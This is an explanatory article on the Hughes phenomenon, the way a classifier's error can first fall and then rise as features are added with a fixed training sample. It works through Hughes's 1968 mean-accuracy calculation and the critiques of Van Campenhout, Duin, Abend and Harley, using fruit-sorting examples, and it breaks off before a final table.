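# The Hughes phenomenon: why a classifier's error can fall and then rise as features are added

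## Why extra information should not hurt a classifier, and what a finite sample changes

The Hughes phenomenon is an effect in statistical classification, which sorts objects into classes based on measurements. When a classifier has a fixed number of examples to learn from, measuring more properties of each object often lowers the classifier's error at first and raises it later. The effect is named after Gordon Hughes, an engineer at the American firm Autonetics, who calculated such a curve in 1968 in *On the Mean Accuracy of Statistical Pattern Recognizers*. Builders of recognition machines had already run into it. It troubled them because it seems to contradict the maxim "to measure is to know", which the pattern recognition blog 37steps traces to Lord Kelvin. The maxim does hold for classifiers when the relevant probabilities are known, but the Hughes phenomenon can arise when they have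 to be estimated from a sample.

### Sorting fruit

*Supervised Classification* (Loog, 2017) introduces the subject with a machine that tells apples from oranges. The machine measures a few properties of each fruit, such as its weight or whether its skin is pitted. Each measured property is a feature (older papers also use "measurement" or "variable"), and the two kinds of fruit are the classes. The builder gives the machine only a training set, which is a number of fruits with their correct labels. A training procedure turns this set into a classifier, a rule that assigns a class to every combination of feature values.

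The rule is meant to label new fruit, and its true error is the probability that it mislabels one. The builder can estimate this with the test error, the share of mistakes the rule makes on labelled fruit not used in training. Mistakes on the training fruit are a poor guide to the true error because the procedure fitted the rule to those fruit.

### With known probabilities, a new feature cannot hurt

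Suppose for the moment that the builder knows every probability exactly. Call the classes $A$ and $B$, let $x$ stand for one combination of feature values, and write $P(A,x)$ for the probability that a randomly drawn fruit belongs to $A$ and shows $x$. Any rule must choose one class for each $x$, and it then errs on all the fruit of the other class that show $x$. The best choice is the class with the larger joint probability, which leaves the smaller one as unavoidable error. Adding up over all combinations gives

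$$\varepsilon^* = \sum_x \min\{P(A,x),\,P(B,x)\}.$$

This is the Bayes error, the lowest error any rule can reach with the given features. (For continuous features, an integral replaces the sum.) Suppose apples and oranges are equally common, and 80% of oranges but only 20% of apples have pitted skin. Pitted oranges then make up 0.4 of all fruit and pitted apples 0.1, while smooth apples make up 0.4 and smooth oranges 0.1. The Bayes error is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.

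Now add a feature $z$. Each old combination $x$ splits into several finer ones, and the probabilities of the parts add up to that of the whole, so

$$\sum_z \min\{P(A,x,z),\,P(B,x,z)\} \;\le\; \sum_z P(A,x,z) \;=\; P(A,x).$$

The same holds with $B$ in place of $A$, so the left side is no larger than the smaller of $P(A,x)$ and $P(B,x)$. Summing over $x$ shows that the Bayes error cannot rise. A rule may ignore $z$, so every rule that uses the old features is still available after $z$ is added, and the best available rule cannot be worse than before.

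The proof needs no assumption about the distributions or about independence between features. Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues (2012) wrote it out for the special case of independent yes-or-no features in *Pre-Selection of Independent Binary Features*, a study of which clinical signs help to diagnose scrapie in sheep. They remarked that researchers in pattern recognition treat the result as a postulate and seldom give the proof.

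A new feature leaves the Bayes error unchanged if it never changes which class is more probable. This is true of a worthless feature, but it can also be true of an informative one. Suppose 60% of apples and 30% of oranges still carry a leaf, whatever their skin. A leaf then doubles the odds in favour of apple, but a pitted fruit with a leaf is still more likely to be an orange, and a smooth fruit without one is still more likely to be an apple, so the error remains 0.2.

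### The price of estimating

In practice the builder has only the training set. The usual approach, called the plug-in rule, is to estimate the probabilities from this sample and use the estimates in the optimal rule as if they were the true values. Duin (1978), in *On the Accuracy of Statistical Pattern Recognizers*, describes the general method, which is to assume a family of distributions and estimate its parameters. The simplest version counts how many training examples of each class have each value of $x$. The rule is guaranteed to be optimal only when it uses the true probabilities. Abend and Harley, commenting on Hughes's paper in 1969, called the substitution "only an ad hoc approximation" to the procedure that would be best given the sample.

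The cost is easy to write down. Where the estimates put the two classes in the wrong order, the rule incurs the larger joint probability as error instead of the smaller, so it loses the difference between them. Averaged over random training sets, the error is

$$\bar\varepsilon = \varepsilon^* + \sum_x |P(A,x)-P(B,x)|\cdot\Pr(\text{wrong order at } x),$$

where a tie, which the rule settles by a coin toss, counts as half a wrong order. The left side is the expected error. The sum on the right is the excess error, the price of estimating from a finite sample, and it cannot be negative.

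Suppose the machine records only the skin and has the smallest possible training set, one apple and one orange. With probability 0.64 the orange is pitted and the apple smooth, and the machine learns the optimal rule, which has error 0.2. With probability 0.04 the apple is pitted and the orange smooth, and the machine learns the reverse rule, which has error 0.8. With probability 0.32 both fruits have the same skin, and the machine can only guess, with error 0.5. The expected error is 0.64 × 0.2 + 0.04 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.32.

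The machine could then record one more feature. It might be whether the weight in whole grams is odd or even, with both equally likely for apples and for oranges, or whether the flesh divides into segments, which separates the two fruits perfectly.

| Features recorded | Bayes error | Excess error | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Skin, odd or even weight | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
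| Skin, segments | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The odd-or-even feature leaves the information from the skin intact, so the Bayes error stays at 0.2. But the machine now has four combinations to learn about instead of two, and still only two fruits to learn from, so it guesses more often. With $k$ such worthless features the expected error is $0.5 - 0.18/2^k$, which rises towards the 0.5 of pure guessing as $k$ grows. A builder who knew that the feature was worthless would leave it out, but two fruits are too few to show this. The segments also raise the excess error, from 0.12 to 0.16, but they help overall because they lower the Bayes error by much more.

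### Where the U comes from, and why nothing guarantees it

A feature curve plots error against the number of features, with the size of the training set held fixed. The usual explanation of its shape uses the two terms above. If the builder adds the most useful features first, the Bayes error drops steeply and then flattens out, because later features have little left to contribute. The excess error keeps growing, because each feature adds more quantities to estimate from the same examples. The curve falls while the Bayes error drops faster than the excess error grows, and rises once the excess error grows faster, which makes it U-shaped.

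The equation itself does not imply that the Bayes error levels off or that the excess error grows as features are added; these are assumptions about the problem and the classifier. Kuncheva and colleagues give an example with two classes of probability 0.3 and 0.7 and two binary features. The Bayes error is 0.3 with no features, 0.22 with the better feature alone, and 0.123 with both, so the second feature lowers the error by 0.097, more than the 0.08 from the first. They also show that a feature that does not reduce the error at some $x$ can do so once another feature has split that $x$ in two. The excess error does not always grow either, since, as Duin notes, one very good feature can bring both terms to zero.

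Hua, Xiong and colleagues (2005), in *Optimal number of features as a function of sample size*, trained seven kinds of classifier on up to 30 features, drawing thousands of random training sets for each setting. In many cases the error fell and then rose as features were added, but in some it only fell. For the perceptron, a simple linear classifier, they found a range of sample sizes at which the error fell, rose and then fell again. With ten training examples, they followed one such error curve out to 400 features and saw no lasting rise.

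They split the expected error slightly differently, into a design cost and the error of the best rule *of the chosen type*, such as the best straight-line boundary. The excess error defined above is measured from the Bayes error instead, so for a linear classifier on a problem whose ideal boundary is curved, it includes a part that no amount of data would remove. The argument about ignoring a feature also applies to their version, as long as the chosen type includes rules that give the new feature no weight.

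### One classifier, one problem, many problems

Statements that "the error rises" can refer to three different quantities, and a good deal of confusion in the literature comes from running them together. Duin separates them carefully. If $S$ is a training set drawn for a problem $P$ (a problem being one particular set of class probabilities), then

- $\varepsilon(S)$ is the error of the single classifier trained on $S$;
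- $\bar\varepsilon = E_S[\varepsilon(S)]$ is the expected error, averaged over training sets for the one fixed problem;
- $E_P\,E_S[\varepsilon(S)]$ is the mean error, averaged again over a whole family of problems.

Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, draw the same distinctions in modern notation and call the last one the "problem-average". Computing it requires a prior, which is a probability distribution over the problems in the family.

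The error of a single trained classifier can rise by chance as features are added. When the classes overlap, a few unrepresentative examples can make a useless feature look useful. In an experiment on 37steps with a standard set of sonar recordings, the error curves from different random splits of the data varied widely. Only their average over 50 splits showed a fairly clear turning point, at about 15 features.

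The expected error averages out the luck of drawing a particular training set. Calculating it exactly requires the true distributions, so it is used mostly in theory and simulation. Duin acknowledges that such results have no direct practical value, because a practitioner usually has only the training set. They still show what can happen and under which conditions.

The mean error measures how a training procedure performs across a family of problems, and it can fall even when the expected error rises on many of them. Suppose the second feature is as worthless as odd or even weight in half of the problems and as good as segments in the other half. Adding it raises the expected error from 0.32 to 0.41 in the first half and lowers it to 0.16 in the second, so the mean error falls from 0.32 to (0.41 + 0.16)/2 = 0.285. The mean can also rise while the expected error falls on many problems, so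 a rising mean does not prove that the error rises on the problem at hand.

Hughes calculated mean accuracy over all problems of a given size, treating all possible sets of class probabilities as equally likely. He warned readers that other authors had used "mean" for an average over the measurements within one fixed problem. Accuracy on any actual problem may be higher or lower than his mean. Hua and colleagues object more strongly that in practice there is only one probability model, and that realistic models are not all equally likely. Their objection is fair when the mean is used to choose the number of features for one task, but weaker when it is used as a summary for someone who must build many similar classifiers.

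### What counts as peaking

A feature curve that rises for one step and then resumes its fall should not count as the Hughes phenomenon. Chandrasekaran and Jain, who worked on the problem through the 1970s, used the word "peaking" only for a permanent increase, and Duin adopted their convention. Here, too, peaking means a lasting rise of the feature curve after its minimum. The rise from 0.32 to 0.41 in the fruit example is peaking if every later feature is another coin flip, but not if the next feature is segments. The perceptron curves that rise and fall again do not show peaking.

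A proof that accuracy tends to 100% as features accumulate rules out a lasting rise in error, but not a temporary one. *Comments on "Independence, Measurement Complexity, and Classification Performance"* (Duin, 1977) makes this point about conditions that Chandrasekaran and Jain had proposed. Accuracy tends to 100% under those conditions but may not improve steadily, so "local peaking is possible". A plot of real data always stops at some number of features, so if the error rises, the plot can show only that it had not come back down by that point.

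Most papers use "peaking", "peak effect" and "Hughes phenomenon" interchangeably. *On the Peaking of the Hughes Mean Recognition Accuracy* (Van Campenhout, 1978) uses "Hughes paradox" and tries to explain the paradox away. Hughes's name has stuck to the effect despite serious objections to his own calculation, as 37steps complains. "Peaking" also has a second meaning. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (2022) uses it for a high point in the error on a learning curve, which plots error against the number of training examples with the features fixed, and warns against confusing the two meanings.

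In the older papers on features, Hughes and many who followed him plotted accuracy, which is one minus the error, so their curves rise and then fall. The peak, which gave the effect its other name, "peaking", marks the number of features at which the error is lowest.

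## Hughes's 1968 calculation, worked through

In the fruit example, whether the error rose depended on which feature came next. Hughes wanted a result about recognition machines in general, and the mean accuracy he calculated depends only on the number of cells, the size of the training set and the probability of each class. When the classes are equally common, the algebra is short enough to do by hand. It shows that, as the number of cells grows, mean accuracy rises to a peak and then falls back towards the 50% expected from guessing.

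### The model

The calculation has two classes and one measurement that can take $n$ different values, or cells. Several features can always be combined into one such measurement, with a cell for each combination of their values. If the features have $n_1, n_2, \dots, n_r$ possible values, then $n = n_1 n_2 \cdots n_r$. Skin and leaf in the fruit example give four cells, and ten yes-or-no features give 1,024. Hughes called $n$ the measurement complexity. He saw no loss in leaving out continuous features, since every instrument has finite precision.

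The probability that an object of the first class falls in cell $i$ is $u_i$, and the same probability for the second class is $v_i$. The $u_i$ and $v_i$ are non-negative, and each set adds up to 1. Each choice of these numbers defines one problem, and Hughes's prior makes every allowed choice equally likely, with the $u_i$ independent of the $v_i$. He did not assume that features are independent or that neighbouring cells have similar probabilities.

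He defended this lack of structure with data from a machine that distinguished industrial from residential areas in aerial photographs by the density of edges, sorted into 32 cells. In one class the share of examples jumped from 0.049 in cell 31 to 0.152 in cell 32, and Hughes put the probability that such a jump was real at about 97%. He concluded that no smooth curve would fit these histograms. The argument is weaker than the 97% figure suggests, because he singled out this jump after seeing the data. The two histograms contain 62 pairs of neighbouring cells, and some of those pairs will differ a good deal by chance.

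The machine learns from $m$ training examples in total, divided between the classes in proportion to their probabilities. When the classes are equally common, each supplies $M = m/2$ of them. The machine estimates each cell probability by its relative frequency, the share of that class's examples that fell in the cell. Braga-Neto (2009) points out in *Classification and Error Estimation for Discrete Data* that, for equally common classes, the plug-in rule then amounts to a majority vote among the training examples in each cell.

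### Accuracy with known probabilities

Suppose first that all the probabilities are known and the classes are equally common. In cell $i$ the classifier picks the class with the larger of $u_i/2$ and $v_i/2$. The prior is the same for every cell, so each cell contributes the same amount to the accuracy on average, and the mean accuracy is $n/2$ times the mean of $\max(u,v)$ for a single cell.

Hughes found this mean by integrating over all the cell probabilities in turn. There is a shorter route. The probability that $u$ exceeds some value $t$ is $(1-t)^{n-1}$: if one cell already holds $t$, the remaining $1-t$ can be spread freely over all $n$ cells, and the set of ways to do so is a copy of the full set, shrunk by the factor $1-t$ in each of its $n-1$ dimensions. The larger of $u$ and $v$ exceeds $t$ unless both fall short of it, which has probability

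$$1-\bigl[1-(1-t)^{n-1}\bigr]^2 = 2(1-t)^{n-1}-(1-t)^{2n-2}.$$

The mean of a non-negative quantity is the integral of the probability that it exceeds $t$. Integrating from 0 to 1 gives $\frac{2}{n}-\frac{1}{2n-1}$, and multiplying by $n/2$ gives the mean accuracy

$$1-\frac{n}{2(2n-1)} = \frac{3n-2}{4n-2}.$$

A single cell carries no information, so the formula gives an accuracy of 1/2. Two cells give 2/3 and twenty give 0.744. As $n$ grows, the accuracy approaches 0.75. For classes with unequal probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, the limit is $1-p(1-p)$, which is 0.84 when one class makes up a fifth of all objects.

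Even a classifier that knows the cell probabilities exactly and has unlimited cells misclassifies one object in four on average, because of the prior. Cell probabilities chosen at random seldom keep two classes well apart, and finer cells do not help, because the prior fills them at random too. Braga-Neto cites the low ceiling on accuracy as a sign of how conservative the approach is. R. Y. Kain extended the calculation to many classes in *The Mean Accuracy of Pattern Recognizers with Many Pattern Classes* (1969). With $q$ equally common classes, the ceiling is $(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1q)/q$, which is 0.61 for three classes and 0.29 for ten. Kain observed that the average includes many problems in which people would not regard the classes as different at all, and concluded that such averages are of no help in practice.

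### Accuracy with a finite sample

Now the classifier has only $M$ examples of each class. In a given cell, let $s$ be the number of examples from the first class and $r$ the number from the second.

If all sets of cell probabilities are equally likely, then so are all the possible sets of counts, that is, all the ways of dividing $M$ examples among $n$ cells. There are $\binom{M+n-1}{n-1}$ of them. To find those with at least $k$ examples in the given cell, put $k$ there and divide the other $M-k$ freely. The probability of at least $k$ examples is therefore

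$$Q_k=\binom{M-k+n-1}{n-1}\Big/\binom{M+n-1}{n-1}.$$

The counts also tell something about the true probabilities. Among the problems that could have produced the sample, weighted by how readily they produce it, the mean of $u$ is $(s+1)/(M+n)$, as if the sample had contained one extra example in every cell. For the second class the mean of $v$ is $(r+1)/(M+n)$. The machine chooses the class with the higher count, so the cell adds on average

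$$\frac12\cdot\frac{\max(s,r)+1}{M+n}$$

to its accuracy. A tie makes the two means equal, and it then makes no difference on average which class the machine guesses.

What remains is the mean of $\max(s,r)$. For a whole number that is never negative, the mean is the sum over $k$ of the probability of reaching at least $k$. The larger count reaches $k$ with probability $1-(1-Q_k)^2 = 2Q_k-Q_k^2$. The $Q_k$ by themselves add up to the mean of $s$, which is $M/n$, because the $M$ examples are spread evenly over the cells on average. Writing $S=\sum_{k=1}^{M}Q_k^2$, the mean of the larger count is $2M/n-S$. Multiplying the contribution of one cell by $n$ gives

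$$\text{mean accuracy}=\frac{n+2M-nS}{2(M+n)}.$$

Hughes published a more general equation, a double sum over $s$ and $r$ that also covers unequal classes, and evaluated it by computer. His equation reduces to the formula above for equal classes with $M$ examples each. Four decades later, Braga-Neto recomputed the curves from Hughes's expressions and found that they closely matched the 1968 plot.

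With just one example of each class, the formula reduces to $\frac12+\frac{n-1}{2n(n+1)}$. Two cells and three cells give the same accuracy, 0.583, and beyond that the margin over guessing shrinks roughly as $1/(2n)$. Each added yes-or-no feature doubles $n$ and so cuts the margin almost in half.

### Ten training examples

Take $m=10$, so that $M=5$, and three cells. Five examples can be divided among three cells in $\binom{7}{2}=21$ ways. The probabilities that a given cell receives at least 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 of them are 15/21, 10/21, 6/21, 3/21 and 1/21. They add up to 5/3, which is $M/n$, as they should. Their squares add up to $S=371/441=0.841$. The mean accuracy is then

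$$\frac{3+10-3\times0.841}{16}=0.655.$$

The same steps for other values of $n$ give the right-hand column below. The middle column comes from $(3n-2)/(4n-2)$.

| Cells $n$ | Mean accuracy, known probabilities | Mean accuracy, ten training examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.639 |
| 3 | 0.700 | 0.655 |
| 4 | 0.714 | 0.654 |
| 5 | 0.722 | 0.650 |
| 10 | 0.737 | 0.620 |
| 100 | 0.749 | 0.523 |

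The gap between the columns is the excess error, averaged over problems. It grows at every step, from 0.028 at two cells to 0.226 at a hundred. From two cells to three, the known-probability accuracy rises by 0.033 and the excess error by only 0.017, so the machine's accuracy improves. From three to four, the known-probability accuracy rises by 0.0143 and the excess error by 0.0147, so the machine's accuracy falls slightly. The peak is very flat. With five cells the machine's accuracy is only half a percentage point lower than with three, and even with ten it is well above guessing.

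### How the best number of cells grows with the sample

Hughes tabulated the best $n$ for training sets of up to 1,000 examples, again for equal classes. The last column here is a simple approximation, explained below the table.

| Training examples $m$ (both classes together) | Best $n$ | Mean accuracy at best $n$ | $\frac12+\sqrt{m/2}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.5833 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.6548 | 2.7 |
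| 20 | 4 | 0.6791 | 3.7 |
| 50 | 6 | 0.7031 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 8 | 0.7161 | 7.6 |
| 200 | 11 | 0.7257 | 10.5 |
| 500 | 17 | 0.7345 | 16.3 |
| 1,000 | 23 | 0.7390 | 22.9 |

Duin restates Hughes's accuracies as errors and describes the training set as $m$ objects *for each class*, but the numbers fit only if $m$ is the total across both classes. With ten examples of each class, the formula gives an accuracy of 0.674 for three cells and 0.679 for four, and Hughes lists 0.679 under $m=20$.

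When the sample is much larger than the number of cells, the formula is close to

$$\frac34-\frac{1}{4(2n-1)}-\frac{2n-1}{8m}.$$

The second term is the accuracy the machine loses by using so few cells, and it shrinks as $n$ grows. The third term is the mean excess error, and it grows in proportion to $2n-1$. Their sum is smallest where the two are equal, at $n=\frac12+\sqrt{m/2}$. So the best number of cells grows only as the square root of the sample size, and doubling it takes four times as many examples. Each added yes-or-no feature doubles $n$, so four times as much data supports about one more feature. With 1,000 examples, four such features (16 cells) and five (32 cells) both give a mean accuracy of about 0.738. Braga-Neto, who plotted the curves against the number of yes-or-no features, concluded that three features require at least 60 training examples.

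Such advice depends heavily on the prior, and for most real problems it is too cautious. Braga-Neto's example is a single fixed problem with 20 training examples. The first class is concentrated in the first few cells and the second in the last few, and each tails off by a power law. The expected error falls until there are 16 cells and then rises, whereas the best number of cells in Hughes's table would be four. Abend and Harley, who praised Hughes's paper, also thought that accuracy peaks at a much higher $n$ in practical problems.

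Mean accuracy also falls only slightly when $n$ goes past its best value. Hughes had 315 examples for his aerial photographs and used 32 cells, although the best number for that many examples is about 13. The mean accuracy is 0.723 at 32 cells and 0.729 at the peak. He noted that the accuracy on the photographs was above the mean, but he measured it on the same histograms that defined the rule, so the comparison means little. Braga-Neto cites the general result that a majority vote's error on its own training examples is, on average, no higher than the Bayes error.

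The mean also doesn't show how large the excess error can be on a single problem. Braga-Neto quotes an upper bound on the excess error of about $1.075\sqrt{n/m}$, which holds whatever the problem's probabilities. For $n = 23$ cells and $m = 1{,}000$ examples, the bound is 0.16, nearly thirty times the mean excess error in Hughes's family. The bound has to cover the worst case, which may be far from any problem that someone building a classifier meets.

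### Empty cells

The main reason for the long decline is already familiar from the fruit example. Most cells end up with no training example, and the machine can only guess there. Duin isolated this cause in an example where nothing else can go wrong. Let $n$ be even. Objects of class $A$ fall only in the first half of the cells, each with probability $2/n$, and objects of class $B$ only in the second half, again with probability $2/n$ each. The classes never overlap, so the Bayes error is zero for every $n$. A single training example in a cell settles which class belongs there. The machine errs only if the cell of the new object received none of the $m$ training examples of that object's class, which has probability $(1-2/n)^m$, and if it then guesses wrong. The expected error is

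$$\bar\varepsilon=\tfrac12\left(1-\tfrac{2}{n}\right)^m.$$

Here $m$ is the number of examples per class. With five examples of each class, the expected error is zero for two cells, 0.016 for four, 0.16 for ten and 0.45 for a hundred. Each figure is for one specific problem at that $n$, with no averaging over a prior.

Duin did not think that empty cells explain everything about Hughes's curves. What surprised him was how early the peak comes, and he attributed this to the cells that do contain examples, whose error is also large. The formula for ten examples bears him out. In Hughes's model the probability that a new object lands in a cell with no training example of either class is

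$$\frac{n}{M+n}\left(\frac{n-1}{M+n-1}\right)^2.$$

A classifier given the true probabilities would classify about 74% of such objects correctly, so guessing lowers the probability of a correct classification by about 0.24. The excess error therefore has two parts, one from empty cells and one from cells with misleading counts.

| Cells $n$ | New objects that land in an empty cell | Share of the excess error due to empty cells |
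|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 16% |
| 4 | 6% | 25% |
| 10 | 28% | 57% |
| 100 | 86% | 95% |

Near the peak, most of the lost accuracy comes from cells where a few examples give a tie or point to the wrong class. If a cell holds one example of class $A$ and none of class $B$, the classifier chooses $A$, although the true probabilities may well favour $B$. As the number of cells grows, empty cells become the main source of lost accuracy and bring the accuracy down to 50%.

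### Twenty-three cells against ten billion

Hughes knew that his optimal cell counts looked very small next to those of the machines of his day. In his example, a pattern has ten measurements with ten possible values each, which gives $10^{10}$ cells. Telling two classes apart then requires estimating about twenty billion cell probabilities. A thousand examples can occupy at most a thousand of those cells, and for that many examples his table gives an optimum of 23 cells.

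Hughes answered that "only 23 values are statistically significant" and that the designer had defined the measurement badly. His remedy was to map the ten billion values onto about 23 before working out the classification rule. In his sketch, the designer scores the ten measurements by how much information they give about the class and discards the five worst, which leaves $10^5$ cells. A separate small rule then reduces each remaining measurement from ten values to two. The five two-valued measurements form $2^5=32$ cells, not far above 23, and the machine can learn the final rule from those. He offered this as a framework for further work, not a finished technique.

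The general advice to reduce detail before learning from a small sample does not depend on the exact optimum. The number 23 is less reliable, because it is the best $n$ for problems whose cell probabilities are random. Sensibly grouping the ten billion values would produce problems with classes much further apart. The scores used to discard measurements also have to come from data, and Hughes's formula leaves out the errors made at that stage.

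The ten billion cells are a problem only because the rule estimates every cell separately. If the ten measurements were independent within each class, each measurement would need only nine probabilities, so 90 would describe the distribution for a class. Hughes deliberately excluded such assumptions from his model.

### When one class is commoner

When one class is more common than the other, Hughes's curves show that a trained classifier can do worse than one that ignores the measurements. Suppose the rare class makes up 20% of all objects. A classifier that always chooses the more common class is right 80% of the time. On Hughes's curves for finite samples, accuracy falls below 0.8 once the number of cells $n$ is large enough. It then rises slowly back towards 0.8 as empty cells, which he assigned to the more common class, come to dominate. Hughes explained that a Bayes rule is "not necessarily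 optimal" when there are too few data to estimate the probabilities.

This struck Abend and Harley as a paradox, since "Bayes" here means optimal. They attributed it to the use of relative frequencies. The procedure that maximizes mean accuracy estimates each cell probability by its mean given the sample, which is $(s+1)/(m_1+n)$ for a class with $m_1$ training examples, instead of by the relative frequency $s/m_1$.

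A case with ten cells and ten training examples, two from the rare class and eight from the common one, shows the difference. Suppose one rare example and no common example fall in a cell. Relative frequencies give the rare class $0.2\times\frac12=0.1$ and the common class 0, so Hughes's rule chooses the rare class. The corrected estimates are $0.2\times\frac{2}{12}=0.033$ for the rare class and $0.8\times\frac{1}{18}=0.044$ for the common one, so the corrected rule chooses the common class. One example is too little evidence to outweigh prior odds of four to one in favor of the common class. Over all possible samples, Hughes's rule has a mean accuracy of 0.789 and the corrected rule 0.8005.

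Chandrasekaran and Harley then worked out the corrected curves in general and proved that they never fall below the accuracy of always naming the commoner class. They found a new oddity in its place, which they called clamping. For some sample sizes the accuracy sits exactly at that baseline over a whole range of $n$, because no possible sample could persuade the optimal rule to name the rare class. If the rare class has probability 0.2 and supplies a fifth of the examples, their formulas imply the following:

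- With fewer than 5 examples in total, the sample never helps, whatever the number of cells.
- With between 5 and 15, it helps when there are few cells, but beyond some $n$ the accuracy is stuck at 0.8.
- With more than 15, it helps at every finite $n$ from two cells upwards.

Clamping also depends on how the examples are split between the classes. Seven examples divided in proportion, one rare and six common, lead to clamping at large $n$, but clamping never occurs if the designer collects four rare and three common examples instead.

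Hughes accepted the criticism and, in his published reply, called the new rule "the correct Bayes decision procedure that should have been used". He and a colleague, J. A. Lebo, had proposed it in a 1967 report but had not been able to test it. He added that his original aim had been to estimate what accuracy to expect from a standard design when nothing is known about the problem beyond $n$, $m$ and the class probabilities. Duin thought the correction was right but pointed out that it relies on knowing the prior. A designer who does not know that all cell probabilities are equally likely has no particular reason to add one example to every cell, and may still end up with a classifier that does worse than the baseline.

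When the classes are equally common and have equal numbers of examples, the correction doesn't change which class is chosen. It adds 1 to both numerators and $n$ to both denominators, so the rule still picks the class with more examples in the cell. Both tables therefore already give the accuracies of the best possible rule under Hughes's prior, and a flaw in the estimator can't explain the peak. The peak can occur because each $n$ in Hughes's calculation has its own family of problems. If a larger $n$ instead meant the same problems with a feature added, the best possible rule could ignore the extra feature, and its accuracy would never fall.

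## Whether Hughes's curve describes adding features

Van Campenhout argued in 1978 that Hughes's falling curve does not show how adding features affects a classifier, because its points come from "statistically incomparable models". The curve seems to show this because a larger $n$ in Hughes's model can mean either more features or finer measurements of the existing ones.

### Van Campenhout's objection

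Spelled out, the objection has four premises:

1. Each point on Hughes's curve averages over a family of its own, the problems with exactly $n$ cells.
2. A new feature splits the cells of a problem but leaves the probabilities of the old cells alone. Weighing a fruit does not change its skin.
3. Two points on the curve therefore show the effect of a new feature only if the larger family of problems, with the new feature ignored, is the same as the smaller family. It must contain the same problems, each as likely as before.
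4. Hughes's families fail this test. If all sets of probabilities are equally likely for the finer cells, they are not equally likely for the coarser ones.

A drop between two points may therefore come from the change of family rather than from the added feature. Calculating a small case is enough to settle whether the change of family makes a real difference.

### Four cells merged into two

If the cells in Hughes's family of four-cell problems come from two yes-or-no features, such as skin and leaf, a designer who ignores the leaf merges the cells in pairs. Let $t$ be the probability that an object of the first class falls in the merged "pitted" cell. In Hughes's two-cell family, every $t$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. In the merged family, the range of ways to split $t$ between the two pitted cells is proportional to $t$, and the range of ways to split the rest between the two smooth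 cells is proportional to $1-t$. The density of $t$ is therefore $6t(1-t)$, the Beta(2,2) distribution, which is highest at middling values, so the two classes tend to look more alike than in Hughes's two-cell family.

The same probability in the second class is $t'$. If the classes are equally common and the probabilities are known, the best rule has accuracy $\frac12+\frac12|t-t'|$. In Hughes's two-cell family, $t$ and $t'$ are uniform and the mean of $|t-t'|$ is $1/3$, so one yes-or-no feature gives a mean accuracy of 0.667. In his four-cell family, both follow Beta(2,2) and the mean of $|t-t'|$ is $9/35$, so one such feature gives a mean accuracy of $22/35=0.629$.

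The machine now learns from one example of each class. With probability $t(1-t')$ it learns to call pitted objects first-class, with probability $t'(1-t)$ it learns the reverse, and otherwise it guesses. Its expected accuracy is $\frac12+\frac12(t-t')^2$, which for the fruit, with 0.8 and 0.2, gives 0.68 as before. The mean of $(t-t')^2$ is $1/6$ for uniform values and $1/10$ for Beta(2,2), so the mean accuracies are 0.583 and 0.550.

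Hughes's formula gives 0.575 for four cells, so his curve falls from 0.583 at two cells. But a designer whose problems come from the four-cell family gets 0.550 from one feature and 0.575 from both, so the second feature helps.

The same calculation works for larger families. With one example of each class, a cell with probabilities $u$ and $v$ adds $(u-v)^2/4$ to the accuracy on average. If the designer merges a family of $N$ cells into $k$ equal groups, the mean accuracy is

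$$\frac12+\frac{1-1/k}{2(N+1)}.$$

| Family of problems | Seen through 2 cells | 4 cells | 8 cells | 16 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes's 2-cell problems | 0.583 | | | |
| Hughes's 4-cell problems | 0.550 | 0.575 | | |
| Hughes's 8-cell problems | 0.528 | 0.542 | 0.549 | |
| Hughes's 16-cell problems | 0.515 | 0.522 | 0.526 | 0.528 |

Accuracy rises along every row, as the measurement becomes finer and the family stays fixed. Hughes's curve runs down the diagonal (0.583, 0.575, 0.549, 0.528), where the family changes at each step.

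The trouble comes from Hughes's prior, which in effect adds one made-up example per class to every cell. That makes two made-up examples per class with two cells, and 1,024 with the 1,024 cells of ten yes-or-no features. Because these examples are spread evenly over the cells in both classes, adding cells strengthens the prior's assumption that any single feature is equally common in both classes. In the 1,024-cell family, the share of a class that has a given feature is typically within about 1.6 percentage points of one half. When its probabilities are known exactly, one such feature gives a mean accuracy of 50.9%, compared with 66.7% when it is measured alone, in the two-cell family. Hughes's families therefore imply that a feature loses value when nine others are also recorded, which is impossible.

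To keep the two-cell family intact, a designer has to split the made-up examples along with the cells, so that four cells get half an example each. Merging the cells then gives back exactly the uniform two-cell family. With one training example per class, the mean accuracy under this prior rises from 0.583 for two cells to 0.625 for four and 0.646 for eight, and it approaches two thirds. This prior is too optimistic because it assumes that new features keep separating the classes, but its accuracy curve starts at the same point as Hughes's and rises where his falls.

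### Why a known prior rules out peaking

Duin gave a general reason in his 1978 thesis. Suppose the designer knows the prior over problems, and the prior stays consistent as features are added, in the sense of the third premise above. Let $P(A,x,S)$ be the probability, averaged over the prior, of drawing the training set $S$ and then a new object that belongs to class $A$ and shows $x$. For each combination of $S$ and $x$, the best rule picks the class with the larger probability, so the lowest possible mean error is

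$$\sum_{S}\sum_{x}\min\{P(A,x,S),\,P(B,x,S)\}.$$

This has the form of a Bayes error in which the observation includes the training set. A new feature splits each combination of $S$ and $x$ into finer ones, and the first section showed that splitting can never raise a sum of minima. Duin argued that the best rule can always give the new feature zero weight. The result holds however the features depend on each other and however small the training set is.

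Duin noted that Hughes's curve appears to contradict this, since it peaks even when the machine uses the optimal rule for Hughes's prior. He argued that a rule for $n$ cells has no meaning in a space of $n+1$ cells, so the larger machine cannot fall back on it. That is true when going from three cells to four, but a two-cell rule can be applied to four cells by merging them in pairs, and it scores 0.550 there. The larger machine cannot recover the two-cell score of 0.583, because that score comes from a different set of problems.

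The guarantee applies to the mean over the family, so adding a feature can still lower accuracy on an individual problem. Under the consistent prior, mean accuracy rises from 0.583 to 0.625 over a family that includes sorting fruit by skin and by whether its weight is odd or even, yet the second feature makes the fruit sorter less accurate.

### When the designer does not know the prior

The optimal rule also requires the prior, which a designer seldom knows. Duin worked out an example of what happens without it. The objects have yes-or-no features that are independent within each class. A feature present with probability $p$ in one class has probability $1-p$ in the other, and all values of $p$ are equally likely. The table gives the mean error for three ways of estimating the probabilities.

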